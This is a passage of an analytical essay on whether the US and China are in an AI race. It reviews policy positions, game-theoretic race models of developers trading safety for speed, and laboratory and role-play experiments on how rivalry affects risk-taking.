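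Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likewise warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In September 2026 he called for slower AI development, but only as far as American companies could slow down and still keep their lead over China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports his position alongside criticism of it.

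Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence. Even if it did not, the United States would have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States. The plan assumes that the leading government would use its lead to improve safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

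Aschenbrenner is worried about what Beijing will want later, so no Chinese plan could refute his argument. Anyone who disagrees with him has to estimate how much warning the United States would get if Beijing changed its mind, and how much danger American racing would add in the meantime. If the warning would come years ahead, there is little reason to accept that danger now. His argument would be much harder to dismiss if the United States had only a few weeks, provided that a lead really is decisive.

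### Several races with different leaders

Some writers accept that the rivalry is serious but deny that it is one race. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that there is no single finish line or winner. So far, the rivalry does look like several contests.

| Contest | Who is ahead | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States | Chinese models follow within months |
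| Advanced AI chips | United States and its allies | China is subsidising its own |
| Everyday adoption | Depends on the product | China leads in driverless taxis, America in cloud computing |
| Robotics | Unclear | Beijing has made it a priority, which does not show who leads |
| New electricity supply | China | Cheap power cannot replace missing chips |

The adoption figures come from the DigiChina forum. Driverless taxis had reached more than 20 Chinese cities and six American ones by March 2026, according to the law professor Angela Zhang. But by Schaefer's measure, only about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing had moved to the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Firms that keep their own small data centres tend to use scarce chips less efficiently. According to the political scientist Jeremy Wallace, China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in the latest full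 year.

oiip divides the competition differently, into one contest between the United States and China and another for everybody else. Most states, it argues, can get AI that is good enough without building frontier models, because open models catch up so quickly. For the two leading powers it nevertheless considers the race winner-takes-all. These claims are hard to combine. If a lead lasts only months for Brazil's purposes, it is not obvious why it should last longer for China's, unless the leader can do something irreversible in those months.

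The contests also affect one another. Better chips help a country train better models, and better models may help it design robots. If AI came to do most scientific research, the country with the best models might soon lead in everything else, and the races would become one again. The contests will have separate leaders for longer if factories, power stations and customers continue to limit progress.

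A country that is not racing to AGI can still be careless about AI. Schaefer describes how Chinese local governments rushed to build data centres to meet targets, without checking whether there was enough demand or electricity. Zhang says that Chinese regulators often let a new technology spread and step in once concrete harms appear, an approach they now apply to generative AI. A 90% adoption target could similarly pressure hospitals and city governments to install systems before testing them properly.

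### Chinese criticism of the race

Chinese officials and state media mostly treat the race as an American obsession. In September 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chen also quotes Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, who said that American policy was pushing aside safety and long-term risks in order to contain China.

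*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná's essay in Beijing Review, calls race language "not politically neutral". Like Arbel and Tokson, Paraná warns of a security dilemma in which American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance and Chinese advances encourage more restrictions. He accepts, however, that the technological rivalry is real.

The same outlets are proud of Chinese strength. Chen's article ends with an industry analyst who says that the United States will not be able to constrain China's progress. China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) presented AI+ as solidifying China's "position as a global innovation powerhouse", and Xinhua had declared China in the lead after the release of DeepSeek's R1. This is not necessarily hypocritical, since one can be pleased to be ahead without believing that the leader takes everything. But state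 media have as much reason to play the race down as Anthropic has to play it up. China would benefit if Americans stopped thinking in terms of a race, because race arguments help to justify the chip controls.

Official Chinese documents also use the language of rivalry. Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan contains military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions", and he sees striking similarities with the American AI Action Plan. But one of his examples, the phrase about winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", comes from the opening chapter, which is about China's situation as a whole. The chapter on applying AI also uses competitive language, but about industry, calling for China to seize "strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

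### What would count as evidence

Several of these views currently predict much the same behaviour. China would spend less than America on frontier models if it cared only about adoption, but also if it wanted AGI and could not get the chips. The following observations would help to distinguish between the views.

| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| China is not racing to AGI | Chip supplies improve, and most of the new chips go to ordinary users | The government reserves most new chips for one or two laboratories |
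| Beijing is racing in secret | Leading researchers stop publishing; a huge data centre has no visible customers | Laboratories keep giving away their best models even as they reach the front |
| A Chinese lead would be dangerous whatever Beijing intends | A few months' lead in models grows as AI speeds up research | Rivals continue to close such gaps within months |
| There are several races | Countries keep separate leads in models, chips and robots | A lead in models soon brings leads in the rest |

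Some of these signs would be ambiguous. Alibaba might stop releasing open models to earn more from its models, and Chorzempa notes that nothing in the Five-Year Plan prevents it from doing so. An AGI target in the government's annual work report would be clearer, since officials would have to act on it within a year.

The most useful evidence of whether China is running the same race may come from how Beijing uses the ultra-large clusters it is considering. If the government builds one and rents it to manufacturers, hospitals and small firms, it will be following AI+ as written. It will be hard to keep describing the race as an American invention if the government instead gives a single laboratory the whole cluster for a year to train one model.

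## Mathematical models: when competition makes carelessness pay

A race model is a simple mathematical game in which developers choose how careful to be and then compete to finish first. Solving it means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Economists have studied patent races this way since the late 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on their work. Models of AI races add a possible disaster that ruins the losers along with the winner.

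### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known AI race model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

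A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success would be as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines whether skill or corner-cutting decides the race. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, two teams usually differ in capability by more than 1, so recklessness seldom changes the result. If μ is 0.5, any team without precautions beats any team that takes them all.

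In the first case, no team knows any capabilities, even its own. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the AI is safe with probability s and the team values its own safe win e more than a rival's. But the team also causes a disaster slightly more often in the races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

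Safety therefore rises with μ and falls with enmity (e) and the number of teams. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

Once each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams take more precautions and weak teams take fewer, because skipping precautions gives a weak team its best chance of winning. The strongest team still wins, but if all the teams are weak, the winner is dangerous because it too has taken few precautions.

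If everyone's capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can catch up by choosing s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team holds back only if Δ is at least s × e, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being challenged is Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

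Putting numbers into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information can raise the danger because it tells teams when carelessness would help them win. In the second row, two rivals who know nothing take full precautions, because each would win half the time anyway and cutting corners would spoil too many of those wins. If they learn that they are nearly equal, a small cut in safety could decide the race, so both keep cutting. If they learn that they are far apart, they have no reason to cut corners, but the race is no safer than before because they were already taking every precaution.

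Ignorance is always safest in this model, but public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge, as in the third row. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

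### Two developers, careful or fast

A smaller game with invented numbers is easy to solve by hand. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. As before, a developer values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. A fast developer beats a careful one with probability 0.75, and two developers who make the same choice have equal chances of winning. A fast winner causes a disaster with probability 0.1, and a careful winner never does.

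| Value to a developer that is | If its rival is careful | If its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 − 0.5e | 0.925 − 0.675e |
| Fast | 0.925 − 0.25e | 0.9 − 0.45e |

A fast developer with a careful rival wins three-quarters of races, and its AI is safe in 90% of those wins, which is worth 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 to the fast developer. The rival wins the remaining quarter safely, which adds 0.25(1 − e), for a total of 0.925 − 0.25e.

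Against a careful rival, being careful is better if 1 − 0.5e > 0.925 − 0.25e, which means e is below 0.3. Against a fast rival, being careful is better if 0.925 − 0.675e > 0.9 − 0.45e, which means e is below 1/9, or about 0.11.

When enmity is below 1/9, each developer does best by being careful, whatever the other does. Between 1/9 and 0.3, the two are in an assurance game, in which each does best by matching what it expects the other to do. If both are careful or both are fast, neither gains by switching alone.

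Above an enmity of 0.3, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by being fast whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were careful. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, each gets 0.675 if both are fast and 0.75 if both are careful. Even at an enmity of 1, when developers think losing is as bad as a disaster, both would be better off if both were careful.

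### How race talk could change the choice

Race framing could make developers less careful by raising their enmity. A company that expects to lose some customers if a rival succeeds might have an enmity of 0.05, and then its best choice is to be careful. If its managers come to believe that the rival's country would use the AI to dominate theirs, its enmity might rise to 0.8, and then its best choice is to be fast, even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed.

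Developers with an enmity of 1 will accept very large risks. In the example, a developer does better by going fast against a careful rival unless the chance of disaster is above one third, and against a fast rival unless it is above one half. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control". Schmidt and Wang had each urged Washington to win the race. Taken literally, the slogan implies an enmity above 1, because it means preferring disaster to a rival's victory.

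Race framing could also change what developers expect of each other. At an enmity of 0.2, a developer should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will be. An article that lowers its estimate from 60% to 30% is enough to make it go fast, even if its enmity stays the same. The two effects can also combine, because a more hostile developer needs to be more confident that its rival will be careful. The threshold is 19% at an enmity of 0.15 and 71% at 0.25.

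In this middle range, talk of a race can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each developer goes fast if it expects the other to. Below an enmity of 1/9, the prophecy fails because each developer does better by being careful, even against a fast rival. Above 0.3, the prophecy may come true, but it doesn't cause the race, since both developers would go fast anyway. The claim that race talk creates the race therefore assumes that the real situation is something like an assurance game.

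*Against racing to AGI* argues that a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is the only way to avoid domination, and may lead it to conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. The paper starts with the prisoner's dilemma it attributes to supporters of racing, then revises that game in steps. The payoff numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome for a country | Supporters' view | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that a lead brings dominance | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
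|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final column is an assurance game only because of the last revision. In the column before it, racing is never the worse choice, because a country gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. The argument therefore depends on how much cooperation could achieve. Aschenbrenner thinks it could achieve very little. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes him as calling an international treaty on safety "fanciful".

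### When rules and cooperation help

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) also tested a race game with human players. Their paper, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, cites Askell and colleagues (2019) among the writers who warn that race rhetoric and competition may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. The worked example suggests that in the middle range, trust is enough for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* proposes ways for each side to verify that the other is keeping an agreement, and these could supply that trust.

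Above an enmity of 0.3, checking is not enough, because a developer that knows its rival is being careful still gains by going fast. The paper also proposes enforcement, which penalizes breaking an agreement. At an enmity of 0.5, a developer gains 0.05 by going fast against a careful rival, so an expected penalty slightly above 0.05 would give two careful developers no reason to speed up. A penalty above about 0.09 would make care the better choice even against a fast rival.

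Developers could also reduce the difference between winning and losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a pledge by companies to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. In a race model, the pledge encourages safer development because a company loses less if a competitor wins the market. This might work between companies that mainly want money, but it would do little to reassure a government that fears conquest.

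*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when regulation improves on what developers would do anyway. Its simulated developers race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones (s now stands for speed), but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. The more often a developer skips precautions, the more likely the setback is, up to a maximum probability p.

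If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than sales along the way. Suppose that unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but suffer a setback with probability p. Two unsafe developers reach the prize sooner, so without a setback they earn 1.5 times as much per round as two safe ones. Universal safety is better for the group when 1.5(1 − p) is less than 1, so when p is above one third.

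Individual developers choose safety only when the risk is much higher. Two safe developers split the prize equally, as do two unsafe ones, but an unsafe developer takes all of it from a safe rival. Unsafe developers also get their winnings 1.5 times as fast. A developer equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival therefore does better by being unsafe until the risk p reaches 78%.

| Setback risk in a short race (s = 1.5) | Better for the developers as a group | What they tend to do | Use of safety rules |
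|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little effect |

With more than two teams, rules help over a wider range and the top range disappears, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones.

In a long race, regular sales matter more than a distant prize, and safe developers usually do well. Han and colleagues find that developers can then be too cautious, and that society would gain if regulators encouraged some risk-taking. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the prize is near, and AI companies and White House advisers have disagreed about that.

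Social welfare in the model is the average payoff of the developers. By that measure, a 30% chance of a setback is worth taking for a speed advantage of 1.5. This may be sensible if the setback is a failed product, and it remains sensible for the group in a version where the racers share the damage. But the measure would be a terrible guide to a disaster that kills people outside the industry. The model is a good argument against assuming that every race needs the same rules, but it does not show that moderate risks of catastrophe are acceptable.

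### What rivals know, and how many there are

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) find that the danger of public information depends on two assumptions in the Armstrong model. One is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Luck also matters in real races, so they add a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning.

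In a very decisive race, public knowledge of capabilities can be more dangerous than private knowledge, as in the second row of the first table. As luck becomes more important, private knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two. Cutting corners then helps less, and developers who can see that they are far apart take more care. Those who know only their own capability can't tell whether the race is close, so they keep taking risks.

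The other assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems can too, the race becomes more dangerous, because the losers tend to be the weaker developers, who cut more corners, and because every developer is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. Emery and colleagues compare this to cutting carbon emissions, where the result depends on everyone's combined efforts.

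These findings matter for the frontier companies, which learn a lot about each other from public test scores and were nearly level in autumn 2026. In a race this close, such good information about rivals is dangerous if the next model could win everything, but it does much less harm if the lead just changes every few weeks.

The atomic bomb is a real example. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. Emery and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In their model, a developer becomes more careful after learning that a rival is far behind, which apparently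 did not happen in this case.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed over time. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a constant rate below the companies' top speed. Once the more advanced company passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the equilibrium it describes, two equally advanced companies pause if they are slightly above the threshold and race if they are far above it. From far above, safety takes longer to catch up, and in this model going further adds relatively little risk. Agreements to slow down may therefore work best early. Faster safety research helps less than one might hope, since racing can remain an equilibrium even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the companies can go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports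 that in a similar model, hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep to a safe pace.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the number of companies and their resources instead of what they know. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article about the paper from the authors' university (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

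The effect of giving each company more resources changes at the same critical size. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but with few companies they may also make it safer, because each company can do more safety work. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with only a few developers. In the model, a company can also benefit from convincingly committing to go slower, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. This gives executives a selfish reason to call for regulation while they spend billions on development.

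A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete by doing something unsafe that may destroy them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Having two competitors instead of one creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless, probably because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize and so less reason to risk its survival for it. Polborn, who also co-wrote the later paper, has therefore found that more competitors can raise or lower the risk, depending on how they compete. One such model is not enough reason to favour merging or splitting up AI companies.

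### Racing to keep a margin for caution

The Armstrong model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument for racing now to gain a "healthy lead" and using part of it for safety later. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, so doubling its lead doubles its safety until it takes full precautions. But the model assigns capabilities at random, so nobody has to race for a lead. A real developer gets ahead by speeding up, which may make its rival speed up too. If both double their pace, the leader may have the same lead as before and less time. If the contest also makes them more hostile, e rises and the same lead produces less safety.

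Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, and can eventually use them as assistants. A year of research close to the point where models become dangerous may therefore be worth several years of earlier work. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that advanced models can help, but points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation.

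Suppose ordinary development would reach a dangerous stage in six years, and racing would reach it in three with a one-year lead. A racer that used its whole lead for safety work would have four years instead of six. Racing then improves safety only if the extra year with the strongest models helps more than the three years given up. Even that year might not help with the other problems the paper lists, such as writing laws, keeping AI from malicious users or persuading the loser not to start a war. These take time and public discussion, which a better model does not necessarily speed up.

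The leader also has to be able to stop, an ability the paper calls "capability restraint", a term from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use if the company has to release it anyway. A leader that has justified its speed by the danger of losing may find it hard to tell its investors or government that it is now safe to wait. The lead also has to last as long as the pause, and in autumn 2026 companies held first place for days or weeks. A rival that stole the leader's model could end the pause immediately.

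Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) connect these problems to international politics. They see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: that the United States might lose, that the race might start a war, and that humans might lose control of AI. A plan to be careful at the end does not address the danger of war, because a race can start one before anyone has superintelligence. For example, governments with less time to think in a crisis might rely on AI for nuclear decisions. Governments may also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one can then decide the outcome for everyone. A careful leader cannot prevent this unless it can stop the others.

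One proposed alternative to seeking a lead is for a safety-minded country to do safety research and give away the results. No government benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods makes a rival's victory less dangerous only if the rival uses them, and a rival in a hurry may not if they slow it down.

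The case for racing would be strongest if a rival were certain to race whatever anyone did. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on that scenario, which it argues is unrealistic because a country can influence its opponent through deterrence and cooperation. The paper's conclusion is persuasive if Beijing has not yet committed itself to a race. If Beijing does commit itself, the dangers the paper describes remain, but the argument that restraint would avoid provoking Beijing becomes much weaker.

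### Does care really slow developers down?

Nearly all these models assume that developers must give up some safety to go faster. In the worked example, going fast raises a developer's chance of beating a careful rival from 50% to 75%. If it raised the chance only to 55%, being careful would be the best choice whatever the rival did, even for bitter rivals, as long as enmity was below 1.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes rivalry between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma, on the explicit assumption that alignment work, which keeps AI acting as people intend, slows the growth of AI's capability. It measures each economy's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula has no penalty for disaster, so if alignment work slows capability growth, it can only lower a country's score. The formula may describe how some officials think about security,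 but it can't show that racing is rational for a country that also wants to avoid a catastrophe.

Safety work often helps a product succeed. Customers do not want an AI agent that deletes their files, and a company that fixes the fault may gain sales and avoid later repairs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in safety, and that such investment is hard to separate from improving the product. It raises more concern about catastrophes. Customers can see an agent's mistakes, but not a small chance that it will help someone build a biological weapon. The paper cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence of neglect.

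*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "alignment tax" for the time and computing power that safety work takes from development. It cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence that developers are minimising this tax. The closures fit that explanation, but a manager who thought a team's research was unproductive might have closed it regardless of competition.

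The models also usually give all developers the same estimate of the risk. Suppose one developer in the worked example thinks going fast has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the other thinks 2%, and both have an enmity of 0.1. Whatever its rival does, the first developer does best by being careful and the second by going fast. The second would be careless even if it didn't dislike its rival and had heard nothing about a race, so reassurance about its rival would not change its choice. A more accurate estimate of the danger would.

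Finally, the companies in most of these games count only their own losses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that if they also counted any of society's losses, they would find it easier to keep to a safe pace. Rules that make developers pay for harm to other people could have this effect, as long as a company expects to survive the disaster and have to pay.

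## Laboratory race games: how people behave when a rival is ahead

In mathematical race models, developers work out which option has the highest payoff and choose it. In a laboratory game, researchers can set the payoffs and watch what people choose. Fernández Domingos and Han did this with a simplified AI race in an experiment that appeared in July 2026.

### A race for two pounds

Online volunteers played in pairs, each as a company in a "technological race". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. At the end, the player who had gone further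 won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

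The paper's formulas give these average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other, so the choice between always Safe and always Unsafe is an assurance game.

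Real players can switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which makes it harder to keep playing Safe. Someone who plays Unsafe once and Safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one Unsafe move wins the whole prize instead of half, but carries a 10% risk of losing everything.

### What the players did

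Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose them to fit the results. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often those people played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

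The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may explain this, but so may other differences between the groups. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that allowed for nationality, other characteristics and the links between paired players' choices.

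The better-known findings come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not predicted. They examined 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward.

People were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficients for this effect in the two most detailed regressions are 0.61 and 0.64. The smaller one means that a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8 (*e* to the power of 0.61). A player who would otherwise have had an even chance of playing Unsafe would do so about 65% of the time after such a move.

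Those coefficients apply only to a player who was roughly level with the rival and had chosen Safe in the previous round, because the regressions include interaction terms, which let the effect of one factor depend on another. For a player who had also chosen Unsafe, the interaction adds 0.40 to the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move. That move then multiplies the odds by about 2.7 instead of 1.8, though the evidence for this extra effect is weak.

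The interactions matter most for the claim that falling behind makes people reckless. Adding the relevant terms gives the effect of being one step further ahead, in the regression that also includes the player's first move:

| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Odds of playing Unsafe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.30 | 0.74 |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −0.08 | 0.92 |
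| Only the player Unsafe | +0.17 | 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.21 | 1.23 |

After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who were ahead were more cautious than players who were behind. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant in the regression that leaves out the first move (p = 0.11). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is in the opposite direction. Players chose Safe only about 42% of the time, so both did so in a minority of rounds. In regressions without interactions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps partly because choosing Unsafe was how they got ahead.

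Habits also seem to have formed early. People who played Unsafe in the first round had about 1.2 to 1.3 times the odds of playing it in later rounds, although the lower figure is not statistically significant.

The response to the rival's last move is the strongest of these patterns, but even that weakens in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others. The coefficient falls to 0.28, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the matching may therefore reflect how a pair played in general rather than a reaction to one move.

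Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these patterns establishes cause and effect, because a rival's last move was partly a response to the player's own earlier moves. Researchers could test the effect directly by having people play against a computer whose moves are fixed in advance.

### From two players to AI companies

Everyone in the experiment had a rival and played under the same rules, so the results do not show how much rivalry increased risk-taking. Choosing Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did, so some people might have chosen it just as often without a rival.

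Every participant read that the companies were competing for "technological supremacy", so the experiment cannot show whether those words made people more reckless. It is evidence about how people behave within a rivalry, and only indirectly about the effect of describing that rivalry as a race.

The risk in the game also differed from the risk of a dangerous AI. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was far behind was safe. If one player's carelessness could ruin both, people might take more care to avoid hurting the other, or less because they thought a reckless rival would probably ruin them anyway.

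The participants were members of the public with about 20 minutes and at most £5 in bonuses at stake. An AI company has engineers who may object to a release, lawyers who worry about liability and a reputation to protect, but it also has investors who want sales. The game is not a good guide to whether companies would be more or less careful than the volunteers.

### Earlier contests and a laboratory arms race

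Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier contest experiments, which found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes more of the prize. The effect depends on the rules and on the people, including whether they won or lost previous contests.

However, the leader can be the dangerous one. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) had 228 Australian university students play a game in which each member of a pair could buy one weapon per round for a dollar. A player with more weapons could pay to strike, which won no prize but wiped out the other's past earnings and 90% of their later ones. If the two had equal numbers of weapons, a strike ruined both. The instructions used neutral words, calling weapons "tokens" and a strike "deactivation".

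When both players started with nothing, 45% of pairs ended in a strike. When the experimenters gave one player a head start of half a weapon, the figure rose to 70%, and in most cases the player with the head start struck. Average spending on weapons fell from $7.22 to $2.43, partly because many of these races ended early. Because the experimenters created the lead, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the pattern of moves in the AI race game. But it concerns a different danger, which is that someone who is barely ahead will attack before the rival catches up.

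Abbink and colleagues also tried two changes that made the game more peaceful. When players could not see each other's weapons, only 10% of pairs ended in a strike, although players spent about as much on weapons as before. When players had unequal weapons, being able to trade lowered the share from 70% to 27%. A strike then meant giving up future trade, a loss that companies and countries would also have to consider.

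### Role-playing an AI race

Role-playing exercises are more realistic than a choice between two buttons, but harder to interpret. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which they and others ran over four years. Players act as governments and companies in possible futures with advanced AI. The facilitators observed that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, and that corporate interests were hard to align with national ones.

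Such a game can reveal a possibility that a model leaves out. For instance, a race model in which every player is a developer cannot represent a conflict between a company and its own government. People who have played the game might be quicker to notice such a conflict in real life.

We cannot infer from the game how common such conflicts would be. The designers decide what a player gains by going faster, and players who know the exercise is about AI races may think they are supposed to race. No comparison group played the same scenario without a race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also rely on what facilitators remember, and people remember dramatic collapses better than uneventful negotiations.

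### Changing only the words

Researchers have tested the effect of competitive language in other games by changing the description while keeping the payoffs the same. In *What does "clean" really mean?*, Engel and Rand (2014) had about 800 Americans play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. When the instructions described the game as price competition in a market, the odds of cooperation were about half those under neutral wording. Describing the players as a team made no difference. Engel and Rand infer that people assume they are in a cooperative situation unless told otherwise. If the same is true of AI, dropping race language might increase cooperation even if talk of teamwork does not.

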